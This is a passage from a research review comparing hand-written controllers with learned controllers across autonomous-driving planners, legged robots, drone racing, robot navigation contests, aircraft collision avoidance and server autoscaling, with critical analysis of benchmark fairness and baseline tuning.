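When learned agents control the surrounding traffic, both rule-based planners score lower, while PlanTF and Diffusion Planner score higher. One older learned planner, however, also loses a point or two. PDM-Closed still leads on the random scenarios but falls behind PlanTF and Diffusion Planner on the hard ones.

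Except for PlanTF on the hard set, planners in learned traffic score within about two points of their results in recorded traffic, which cannot react. Most of the change therefore seems to come from removing the IDM cars, although Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic interaction brings out the strengths of learned planners. Learned traffic may also have a bias of its own, because it resembles the recordings from which the imitating planners learned.

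Test14-hard is a doubtful basis for ranking PDM-Closed because it consists of scenarios where PDM-Closed did poorly, which favors rivals whose own weak scenarios were not selected. In learned traffic, Diffusion Planner avoided a score of zero in 84.2% of the 272 scenarios and PDM-Closed in 80.9%, a difference of nine scenarios that chance could easily explain.

PDM-Closed had a second advantage because its internal score closely resembles the benchmark's. The learned planners of 2023 were trained to copy human drivers, without being given the benchmark's objective. The reverse was true in the drone papers of the third section, where only the learned agent was given the objective.

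A planner can apparently score well without copying the metric closely. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested a textbook planner that ranks candidate paths by its own costs. The planner scored 90.0 on Val14 in recorded traffic and 90.4 in IDM traffic, within 3 points of PDM-Closed. However, Look had tuned those costs against the official score on 84 training scenarios, so the objective influenced this planner's design too.

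The third advantage concerns perception. Every planner on nuPlan receives the true positions of all objects and a detailed map. This treats the planners equally, but a real car has imperfect detections and, in many places, no such map. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the detections, Urban Driver's reactive score dropped from 67 to 64. They report no such test for a rule-based planner.

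### From 2023 to 2026

If learned planners did worse because their training left out the objective, training them on something close to it should help. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained an RL planner for this kind of score. Its reward is the share of the route completed at each step, reduced for minor violations such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode. On nuPlan they added a small bonus for every step survived and trained on 500 million samples.

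The learned planner CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 in recorded traffic, compared with 92.8 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. In 2023, the best learned planner was 20 points behind. CaRL made more progress (94.4 against 92.1) and took 14 milliseconds per decision instead of 104. PDM-Closed had the better collision score, 98.1 against 97.4. If these were simple proportions of the 1,118 scenarios, the difference would be 0.7 ± 1.2 points, so it is not evidence that PDM-Closed is safer.

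The same team tested CaRL in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns and staged dangers. CaRL scored 64 there, and PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored 73. However, PDM-Lite receives the type and parameters of each staged scenario, which no real car could have, and it has special rules for some of them. PDM-Lite also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. The size of the gap also depends on which RL planner is compared. CaRL trailed PDM-Lite by 9 points, but Roach, an older RL planner, scored only 22 when Jaeger and colleagues retrained it, which is 51 points behind PDM-Lite.

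Hybrid planners have the highest Val14 scores. Diffusion Planner alone scores 89.9 in recorded traffic and 82.8 in IDM traffic. When a rule-based module shifts its paths, scores them as PDM-Closed does and picks the best, the scores rise to 94.3 and 92.9. The hybrid therefore scores 4 to 10 points higher than the network alone, but only about one point higher than PDM-Closed, which doesn't use the network. On Test14-hard, the hybrid's lead over PDM-Closed is larger, at 14 points in recorded traffic and 7 in IDM traffic.

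Rules that suit one benchmark can lower performance on another. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* also reports a test on 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle that uses bicycle lanes. PDM-Closed scored 80.95 and Diffusion Planner scored 92.08. For PLUTO, another learned planner, adding its rule-based step lowered the score from 87.77 to 83.49. The paper attributes such drops to designs made specifically for nuPlan. Nobody knows how much of the loss PDM-Closed would recover with its speeds, offsets and scoring retuned for bicycle lanes.

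PDM-Closed also left room for improvement on its home benchmark. It fixes its possible routes at the start and never changes lanes, so a parked van can block it permanently. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends it into a planner called RAD, which searches for a route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, favours paths that end nearer the destination, and relaxes some traffic rules when the way is blocked. RAD also picks from a library of typical human manoeuvres, so it is not purely hand-written. In IDM traffic, RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-hard, 5 points more than PDM-Closed. On InterPlan, which adds obstacles and extra road users to nuPlan scenarios, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42.

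Ghosh and colleagues then combined RAD with LAD, a planner built on a small language model. The combination scored 74 on InterPlan, so almost the entire gain over PDM-Closed came from the better rules. They conclude that many "hard" scenarios are hard mainly because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. The new rules make little difference on ordinary scenarios. On Val14, RAD is 0.2 points ahead of PDM-Closed in one of the paper's tables and 0.9 behind in another.

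Some papers leave out the comparison with rules. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents R²LPL, a method where a planner drives, collects its own mistakes and trains on corrections. Its results table omits planners that rely heavily on rule-based corrections, because their scores mix the quality of the network with that of the rules. This choice is reasonable for studying networks, and the paper states it openly. But the table doesn't show the best way to drive on nuPlan, and it also omits CaRL, a planner that uses no such corrections.

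| Planner | Val14, recorded traffic | Val14, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, recorded traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| RAD (mostly rules) | – | 92.3 | – | 80.5 |
| Look's textbook planner (rule) | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| CaRL (learned) | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| R²LPL, five rounds (learned) | 91.3 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 78.4 |
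| Diffusion Planner with rules (hybrid) | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

On Test14-hard in IDM traffic, R²LPL has the best score in its own paper, but three planners with rules have higher scores reported elsewhere. In recorded traffic, it beats those of the three that have scores. That result needs a caveat because Gong and colleagues both collected the planner's mistakes and retrained it on the test scenarios. They checked that the planner had not simply memorised the human drives, and found that training on those drives raised the score on the hard set by only 0.1 points. The corrections still came from the test scenarios, and a rule-based score helped select them.

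### Sixteen textbook planners with a learned model's perception

Look's main experiment tests planners without perfect perception. UniAD detects and tracks objects in camera images, maps the road and predicts how other road users will move, and then a learned planner chooses the path. Look replaced only this planner. The replacements received UniAD's detections, forecasts and road outlines, including any errors, but no detailed map. They returned six points along the intended path to the same controller, so any difference in driving comes from the planner.

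Each of the sixteen replacements combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to drive along it. The path can be

- a reference line that follows the detected road,
- the cheapest route across a grid (A*),
- a similar search limited to arcs that a car can steer (hybrid A*), or
- a branch of a randomly grown tree of possible paths (RRT*).

A lattice method samples many smooth trajectories around the path and picks the best-scoring one without a collision. An optimiser adjusts steering and acceleration from several starting guesses. The s–t search keeps the path fixed and looks only for the best speed profile. The dynamic window method tries the arcs the car could reach within half a second.

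Look tuned the cost weights and safety margins by random search on 120 training scenes from nuScenes, then used the same settings in HUGSIM, the simulator for the main test. HUGSIM generates realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts cars that block the way, approach or cut across. It has 436 scenarios, and its score is the share of the route completed times an average for safety and comfort. UniAD's planner scored 32.0, nearly the same as the 32.1 another team had measured.

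| Path | Lattice | Optimiser | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine planners did better than UniAD's and seven did worse. The best, hybrid A* with the optimiser, gained 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4. The s–t search did worst because, with settings tuned on nuScenes, it hardly accelerated from HUGSIM's slow start. Tuning it on HUGSIM might have helped.

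| Inserted car | Gain ± standard error | Hybrid A* with optimiser | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the tested car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

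The textbook planner treats most stationary cars as obstacles and searches for a way around them. It hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit it in 31. The textbook planner also checks for collisions with moving cars, using UniAD's forecasts at every time step. This check fails when another car deliberately steers at the car being tested, because the forecasts do not include the turn.

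UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so perception alone cannot explain those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the test using true positions instead of detected ones, which would have shown how many of these crashes were caused by detection errors.

The textbook planner's advantage was 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners' speeds were nearly equal over the first four seconds, and only 4.0 points where it was much slower, so its slower start does not explain the gain.

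A more serious doubt is that some of the gain on HUGSIM may come from detours that another benchmark would penalise. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, and a planner that searches for a way around a parked car will often find one there. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, searched paths lost points for cutting corners through that lane, and hybrid A* with the optimiser scored only 81.6 on Val14, 8 points less than the lattice on the mapped route. Look mentions the missing penalty as a limitation but does not measure its effect.

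Several learned models still score higher. WA-JEPA scores 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, and the best published scores in other versions of the simulator are 48.7 and 54.7. These models use their own perception, so their lead may come from better perception, better planning or both. UniAD's planner was also trained by imitation. RL did much better than imitation in nuPlan's reactive traffic, but nobody seems to have given UniAD's detections to a planner trained by RL.

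### Picking the best of sixteen

Choosing the best of sixteen planners by their test scores inflates the result, just as choosing the best of several seeds does. If all sixteen were exactly as good as UniAD's planner, with independent standard errors of about 1.5 points, the top scorer would appear to gain about 2.6 points by chance. The actual gain of 9.7 points is far too large to come from selection alone. The runner-up, which uses the same optimiser but finds its path differently, gained 9.0. Look points out that the standard errors are probably too small, since many scenarios are variants of the same scene, but even doubling them would leave a clear gain.

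The choice matters more to someone who has to pick a planner before the test. The lattice on a reference line or mapped route had the lowest path error or the highest score on both nuScenes and nuPlan. Someone who chose it for HUGSIM based on those results would have gained 2.8 points, which is less than two standard errors. All sixteen planners average 33.5, which is 1.5 points above UniAD's score.

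The experiment shows that a good hand-written planner exists for UniAD's perception. It is much weaker evidence that an engineer would have found that planner without trying several on HUGSIM. A fair test would choose the planner on half of the base scenes and report its score on the other half. It would also choose UniAD's planner this way, from several training runs or settings, whereas Look tested a single published version.

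### Reference drivers as a safety bar

Regulators need a standard that does not depend on which planners were compared. One solution is a reference driver, a simple model of how a good human would react to danger. The model typically waits for a set reaction time and then brakes at a set strength. The automated car has to avoid at least the crashes that the model avoids. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a reference driver in this way. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed one called NIEON that represents an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the conflict.

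Comparison with such a model is more informative than comparison with the human drivers in recorded crashes. Those drivers all failed to avoid a crash, so almost any attentive driver would look better.

A reference driver is a scripted controller, so it too can be a weak baseline. At 20 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds two metres to its stopping distance and makes the automated car look better. A company that builds both the reference driver and the car can choose the reaction time, whereas a regulation sets the same one for every manufacturer.

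## Robots and aircraft: walking, racing, navigation and collision avoidance

A simple script built from a few sine waves can make a simulated robot walk fairly well on flat ground. Walking seems to need a trained agent more than driving does, because a robot can fall over at any step, whereas cars spend most of their time well within their physical limits, on roads that mark out where to go.

### Walking with sine waves

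Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, wrote a controller that swings every joint back and forth on a fixed schedule. The desired angle of joint i at time t is

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Here a_i is the size of the swing, b_i is its midpoint, and φ_i shifts its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. A PD controller, which is PID without the integral term, converts the angles into torques. Engineers call such a gait open-loop because it doesn't use the robot's sensors. The term has a different meaning in the open-loop tests of the driving section.

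An evolutionary search tuned about a dozen parameters per robot. Raffin and colleagues compared the result with several learning algorithms on five standard simulated robots, with a million simulator steps and ten seeds for each method.

| Robot | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Sine waves | Sine waves, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
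| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer (a jointed snake) | 240 | 334 | 25 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

SAC, the strongest of the RL algorithms overall, scores two to four times as much as the sine waves on every robot except the swimmer. Raffin and colleagues consider the sine waves comparable to PPO, but that comparison is less reliable. PPO's scores for the hopper and the walker are identical, including the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The RL algorithms also used settings from their original papers, apart from one change for the swimmer, while the search for sine-wave settings used ranges chosen for each robot.

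Even so, the sine waves give a useful minimum score for these tasks. A controller with no sensors scores more than 800 on the four-legged robot, so a score of 800 does not show that an agent has learned to balance and react. The sine waves also take less time to run. A million steps on HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 10 for PPO and 80 for SAC.

Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one sensor. SAC's score dropped quickly, while the sine waves were unaffected because they use no sensors. When the team trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the reading and its score dropped much less. SAC's original weakness therefore came partly from training without sensor noise. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did lower the sine waves' score.

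Raffin and colleagues also tested SAC and the sine waves on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC ran at 0.81 m/s and the sine waves at 0.55 m/s. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 m/s, while the sine waves reached 0.36 m/s, the fastest walk yet recorded for that machine. SAC had learned to send rapidly alternating commands that real motors cannot follow, much like the quadrotor agent that trained without motor dynamics. Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the physics during training or penalising jerky commands. The test shows that a smooth script transfers well without extra work, but an agent trained with those remedies might have transferred too.

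A fixed schedule cannot steer, recover from a stumble or detect that a foot has landed early on a rock. Raffin and colleagues consider learned feedback essential for this, and they cite 2022 work by Miki and colleagues in which RL handled harder terrain, with four-legged robots walking outdoors using perception of the ground. Sine waves alone cannot handle such terrain, but they could still supply the basic rhythm while a network corrects it, a hybrid that several teams have tried. Coding agents can also write gaits, as a later section describes.

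### Racing a drone through gates

In drone racing, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared an RL agent with two forms of MPC. Trajectory tracking spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance, then uses MPC to try to reach each point on schedule. Contouring control starts from a rougher path and lets MPC choose the speed, rewarding progress along the path and penalising distance from it. Both are strong baselines, and Romero had helped to develop contouring control.

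The RL agent follows no path. Its reward at each step is

(previous distance to the next gate − current distance) − 0.01 · rotation speed

with 10 points added for finishing and 10 subtracted for a crash. All three controllers rely on the same simplified model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them on that model from 50 starting positions, with a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag. They followed this with a simulator that has more realistic aerodynamics, and then with a real drone.

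| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simplified model, both forms of model predictive control fly faster laps than the learned agent but crash far more often. A time-optimal flight always uses all the available power, which leaves none for correcting errors.

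The 0% on the real drone came from tracking at full thrust. When earlier researchers limited the thrust, their drone completed every lap, in an average of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had averaged 5.8 seconds with an expert tuning it at the track. The agent was faster than both and needed no tuning at the track, but it failed in 15% of its attempts. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid crashes would choose the slower tracker over this agent. A slower agent might be just as reliable as that tracker, though, so a comparison of safety would have to match their lap times.

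Song and colleagues then investigated why the agent won. They trained a second agent on MPC's tracking objective, with the same cost formula. It followed the planned flight less accurately than MPC, and both failed in the realistic simulator. A third agent, trained to make progress towards the gates but without random variation in the physics, passed every gate in both simulators. RL was therefore no better than MPC at optimising the same objective. It won because it could optimise progress through the gates directly, whereas MPC had to follow a plan that became wrong as soon as the drone behaved differently from the model.

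This fits the result of the quadrotor study, where the task was to follow a given curve and a tuned script did nearly as well as the learned agent. A test of MPC with the gate objective is missing. Song and colleagues write that classical methods cannot optimise this objective because it is not convex, meaning that a solver can get stuck at a poor solution. Another kind of MPC generates many random candidate plans and picks the best, which works with almost any objective but might be too slow on a racing drone.

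*Race to Recovery* (2026) concludes that RL has overtaken MPC across racing and drifting. In one of its examples, an agent achieved superhuman lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo with a reward for progress along the centreline and a penalty for hitting walls. Contouring control optimises nearly the same objective, so the agent's advantage in this case may come from dispensing with the planner rather than from a new objective.

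### Navigating between cardboard boxes

Racing leaves several metres between gates. The BARN Challenge, an annual contest at a large robotics conference, leaves a few centimetres on either side of a small wheeled robot. The robot has a flat laser scanner and a top speed of 2 m/s. Teams first compete on 50 unseen simulated courses, with ten attempts at each. A collision scores 0, and a success scores

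T_opt / T, with T counted as at least 2·T_opt and at most 8·T_opt

where T is the robot's time and T_opt is the time for the shortest path at full speed. The maximum is therefore 0.5. The best teams then race through three physical courses built from cardboard boxes.

Scripted planners and learned agents have both won the autonomous navigation challenge first held at ICRA 2022. The first winner used a traditional planner that samples possible motions, with parameters carefully tuned on the practice courses, according to Clearpath Robotics' *Jackal UGV shines in ICRA 2022 autonomous navigation challenge* (2022). Ten teams entered the second contest, and *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023) reports that many still struggled with dense clutter and higher speeds. In 2024, a network trained by imitation won. In 2025, for the first time, none of the top three teams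 used learning (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, 2025). The same was true in 2026, when 17 teams entered (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, 2026).

| Finalist | Simulation score (maximum 0.5) | Successes among the nine counted physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: RRSL | 0.356 | 7 |
| 2025: RobotiXX | 0.487 | 3 |
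| 2025: UVA AMR | 0.348 | 1 |
| 2025: EW-Glab | 0.474 | 1 |
| 2026: IN2BOT | 0.498 | 7 |
| 2026: EW-Glab | 0.488 | 5 |
| 2026: Team Robo | 0.452 | 3 |
| 2026: UFAM + INDT | 0.481 | 0 |

All eight entries are classical, so the finals don't directly compare classical and learned methods. The best learned entry of 2025, an RL agent that came fourth in simulation with 0.461, missed the final because a team member fell ill. The simulation results are stronger evidence, since they include six baselines supplied by the organisers. The best baseline is a learned planner at 0.435, followed by an end-to-end RL agent. Two standard scripts, the dynamic window method from Look's driving study and a planner called E-Band, score no more than about 0.31. A paper that used those scripts as baselines would report a clear win for learning. Yet the top six entries of 2026 all beat the best learned baseline,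 and at least four of them are classical. These teams tuned their scripts for this contest, while the baselines have not improved as much, so the learned planners might also do better with similar tuning.

Performance in simulation is a poor predictor of performance on the physical courses. IN2BOT's score implies a success rate of at least 99.5% in simulation, but it completed only 7 of 18 attempts on the real courses. The contest counts only the three best timed runs per course plus a bonus run, which makes IN2BOT's result seven out of nine. EW-Glab also completed 7 of 18 attempts, but five of them were on one course, where only three counted. It lost most of its session on the third course to wireless interference from a neighbouring race, while IN2BOT's session was undisturbed. IN2BOT's victory over EW-Glab is therefore weak evidence that its method is better.

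IN2BOT's robot plans a route, uses the laser scan to find open directions, and slows down for tight gaps according to hand-written fuzzy rules, which move gradually between settings. A safety filter stops forward motion when an obstacle comes too close. The organisers attribute the success of such systems partly to how easily people can adjust them. The competition rules favour scripts because teams have at least 20 minutes on each course to make adjustments, which is enough to change an obstacle margin but not to retrain a network.

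When the organisers banned adjustments on the first course in 2025, RRSL completed all five runs and the other three teams completed none. RRSL had tuned its fuzzy rules before the event, using statistical experiments and then an optimiser. In 2026, the courses were longer and tighter, and only one of 12 runs without adjustment succeeded.

### Moving through people and traffic

For robots moving through crowds, a common scripted baseline is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). It picks the safe velocity closest to the robot's preferred velocity, assuming that each person will do half of the avoiding. If the simulated pedestrians also follow ORCA, the script has the advantage of being tested against its own model of behavior, as the Intelligent Driver Model was in nuPlan. If they ignore the robot, it swerves only half as far as it should, and an RL agent trained among them can easily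 look better. A fair comparison should therefore include a version of ORCA in which the robot does all of the avoiding, which requires changing only one number. The other usual script is model predictive control (MPC) that assumes everyone keeps walking at their current speed and direction, which fails when people turn or make room.

The choice of measure strongly affects results for simulated vehicles when the obstacles move. The table combines two leaderboards, Wizwand's *Autonomous Navigation on Intersection (Pooled)* (2026) and Wizwand's *Highway Merging on Highway Merging Hard* (2026).

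| Controller | Intersection: success | Intersection: collision | Merging: success | Merging: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 76.6% | 23.1% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| RL (PPO) | 70.2% | 24.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MPC combined with RL | 81.6% | 18.2% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

At the intersection, MPC and RL collide almost equally often, and the hybrid does better than either. In the merging task, the RL agent drove off the road every time, so it had no collisions. The hybrid was not retrained for this task, and the RL agent probably wasn't either. MPC needs no training, so a change of task affects it less. Leaderboards list scores but not tuning effort, so they don't show how much any of these controllers could improve.

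### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Large airliners worldwide must carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Engineers wrote the decision logic of the current version, TCAS II, by hand. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) says that TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of collision but that its logic is difficult to modify. TCAS also produces alerts that pilots consider unnecessary. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) studies those that occur when aircraft pass each other at normal vertical separations of 500 or 1,000 feet.

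The successor, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written logic with a computed table. Engineers write down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a cost for each undesirable event. A computer then finds the best advisory for every situation s by dynamic programming, the method in Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2010). It works backwards from the moment of closest approach using

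J(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected future cost, C is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. In flight, the system only looks up the answer.

As an invented example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.001. The system then issues an advisory only when doing so would lower the chance of a collision by more than about 1 in 1,000 compared with waiting. Raising the advisory penalty reduces the number of advisories but increases the risk of collision, just as a smaller braking margin does. In ACAS X, people choose the model and the penalties and a computer derives the rules from them, so it is neither a script in the usual sense nor a trained network.

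Holland and colleagues report that engineers first optimised ACAS X for greater safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it to suit pilots and controllers. In simulated encounters between cruising aircraft, it has outperformed TCAS. The same settings do not suit approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where TCAS alerts so often that many pilots switch off its instructions. These comparisons use TCAS as installed, so measuring the value of dynamic programming itself would require tuning TCAS's thresholds on the same encounters and with the same objective function.

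The optimised table works well only if its model is accurate. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that the early logic assumed every pilot would respond to an alert in the same way, which can reduce safety when real pilots respond differently. They added random variation to the modelled responses, much as RL researchers vary the physics during training. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the new system gives the same instructions on the same displays, so pilots should notice little difference.

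### Steering a simulated car for one score

The makers of comma.ai's driver-assistance software run a public contest in which scripts and learned agents compete on the same score. Each controller steers a simulated car so that its sideways acceleration follows a target. The simulator is itself a neural network that, according to *comma Controls Challenge v2*, imitates a simple physical model of a car with realistic driving noise. The cost, where lower is better, is

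5,000 · (mean squared error in sideways acceleration) + 100 · (mean squared jerk)

Jerk is the rate at which the acceleration changes. The final test covers 5,000 routes.

In utkarshgill's *the last question* (2026), the supplied PID controller has a cost of about 85, and an agent trained with PPO reduces it to 42.2. The comparison favors the agent, which receives a preview of the next 50 time steps, while the PID controller ignores the road ahead. comma.ai's team had already reached 48.0 with a six-parameter feedback controller tuned by evolutionary search. If the scores are comparable, that simple controller achieves about 37 of the agent's 43 points of improvement over the PID controller. The remaining six points are less certain because scores also depend on the set of routes, and the agent scores 40.7 on 100 routes.

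The agent also took months to develop. For much of that time, PPO worsened a network that had been trained to imitate the PID controller, because the reward omitted the 50-fold weight on tracking, miscalculated jerk by a factor of 100, and scored each command against the car's state before the command took effect. Giving the network the road's curvature, which does not depend on speed, reduced the imitator's cost from 130 to 75 before any RL. Most of the improvement came from understanding the problem, which would also have helped someone writing a script.

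As of April 2026, 42.2 was about the best score for a controller that does not exploit the simulator. Much lower scores are possible because the simulator repeats the same random noise each time it runs a given route. utkarshgill reached 18.3 by using advance knowledge of that noise to search for the best steering commands, but did not submit the result because the method works only on routes whose noise is already known. With the noise switched off, the agent's score falls to 10 or 11, so roughly 30 of its 42 points come from noise rather than poor steering. Using fresh random noise in the final test would prevent this exploit and make the ranking more informative.

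### Which features of a task favour learning

The quality of the available model seems to matter most. A slow wheeled robot goes almost exactly where its controller sends it, and a laser scan shows most of what it must avoid, so the BARN scripts have a nearly complete description of the problem. Aircraft in cruise are predictable enough for engineers to compute every response in advance. For a racing drone, by contrast, the planner's model leaves out battery voltage sag and some aerodynamic effects.

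Such modelling errors matter more in agile flight. With limited thrust, the drone could follow a plan from an imperfect model lap after lap. The learned agent had an advantage only at full power, when the drone could no longer follow such a plan. Legged robots face a different difficulty because forces change abruptly when a foot lands. A fixed rhythm can work on flat ground, where each landing is similar, but on rubble the controller has to react to every step.

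The sensing setup can favour either side of a comparison. Song and colleagues' agent beat three professional drone pilots, but it received its position from an external motion-capture system and reacted with less delay than they did. *Race to Recovery* describes another learned system, Swift, that beat champion pilots using only onboard sensors. The BARN organisers expect learning to be more useful when robots must navigate from camera images, cross rough ground or move among people, because these tasks are hard to reduce to distances from a laser scan.

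## Power grids, servers, buildings and traffic lights

A controller for a data centre, a power grid, an office or a road junction usually has between a few seconds and an hour to make each decision. Its mistakes cause slow web pages, overloaded lines, cold rooms and long queues, and only occasionally anything worse. Operators have run these systems for decades with short scripts, some with only one or two numbers to adjust. Tuning those numbers in a simulator takes little time, yet researchers often skip it.

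### Adding and removing servers

A busy website runs on several identical servers and needs more of them when traffic rises. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, can adjust the number with a one-line rule:

new number of servers = ⌈current number × CPU / 70⌉

CPU is the average processor load in percent, 70 is the target load, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three servers at 90% load, the formula gives ⌈3.86⌉ = 4 servers.

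*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with six RL algorithms on a simulated service that can use one to ten servers. Its benchmark, RLScale-Bench, has six traffic patterns: constant, periodic, steadily rising, randomly drifting, bursty, and a "flash" pattern in which traffic suddenly triples. Each test lasts one simulated hour, with a decision every 15 seconds. A violation is a step in which the slowest 5% of requests take longer than half a second, or more than 5% of requests fail. Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, using only the drifting pattern, so training included no bursts or flashes.

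| Controller | Bursty: cost (rule = 1) | Bursty: violations | Flash: cost (rule = 1) | Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling rule | 1.00 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 1.24 | 13.7 | 1.43 | 19.1 |
| DQN | 1.16 | 17.4 | 1.48 | 32.5 |
| A2C | 1.52 | 12.4 | 1.71 | 23.3 |
| SAC | 1.48 | 8.1 | 1.86 | 18.9 |
| TD3 | 2.08 | 75.0 | 2.48 | 180.0 |
| DDPG | 0.44 | 125.0 | 0.52 | 300.0 |
| Random choices | 2.36 | 33.4 | 2.81 | 68.8 |

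The rule clearly beats PPO on constant, periodic and rising traffic, where neither has any violations and PPO costs 18% to 41% more. On bursty traffic, PPO has less than half as many violations as the rule but costs 24% more. The abstract also lists flash traffic among the patterns where the rule trails the best agents, but in the results the rule has the fewest violations on that pattern. That difference could be due to chance, because PPO's count on flash traffic has a standard deviation of 17.8 across seeds.

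DDPG has the lowest cost on every traffic pattern because it always runs a single server, so a ranking by cost alone would put it first. Zhang and colleagues blame its failure on a mismatch, because DDPG, TD3 and SAC output a continuous number that the benchmark converts into adding or removing up to two servers. But SAC has the fewest violations of any controller on bursty traffic with the same conversion, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may be too few for these three algorithms.

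DDPG averages 989 violations on rising traffic, although a run has only 240 steps, so the counts must measure something other than what the paper defines. Ratios between controllers are probably more reliable than the counts.

### Why the 70% target needs a sweep

Zhang and colleagues call their rule calibrated because 70% is a common production setting. They did not search for a better setting, but their reward function suggests that one exists. It subtracts 0.01 per server per step and 1 per violation, so running one extra server for the whole hour subtracts 2.4 points and improves the total if it prevents at least three violations. The rule had 30 violations on bursty traffic, so it was almost certainly running too few servers to maximize the reward the agents were trained on.

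The simulator's formulas give a rough estimate of the cost of other load targets. A server's load is 5% plus 0.7% for each request per minute, so a 70% target allows about 93 requests per minute per server and a 57% target about 75. On steady traffic, ignoring rounding, the 57% target would need 24% more servers than the 70% target, the same increase as PPO's on bursty traffic. A 49% target would match SAC's cost.

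A lower target would also help with sudden spikes. At 80 requests per minute, one server runs at 61% load and the rule doesn't add another. When traffic triples to 240, the load reading can't go above 100%, so the rule adds only a second server at first and a third at its next decision, 15 seconds later. With a 50% target, two servers would already be running before the spike, and neither would reach full load during it.

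The target may be too low for constant traffic. The rule uses two servers there, while DDPG uses one, at half the cost and with only 0.9 violations on average. With a target of 80%, the rule would also use one server most of the time. So the rule is the cheapest workable controller on all six patterns only if an average of 0.9 violations counts as failure.

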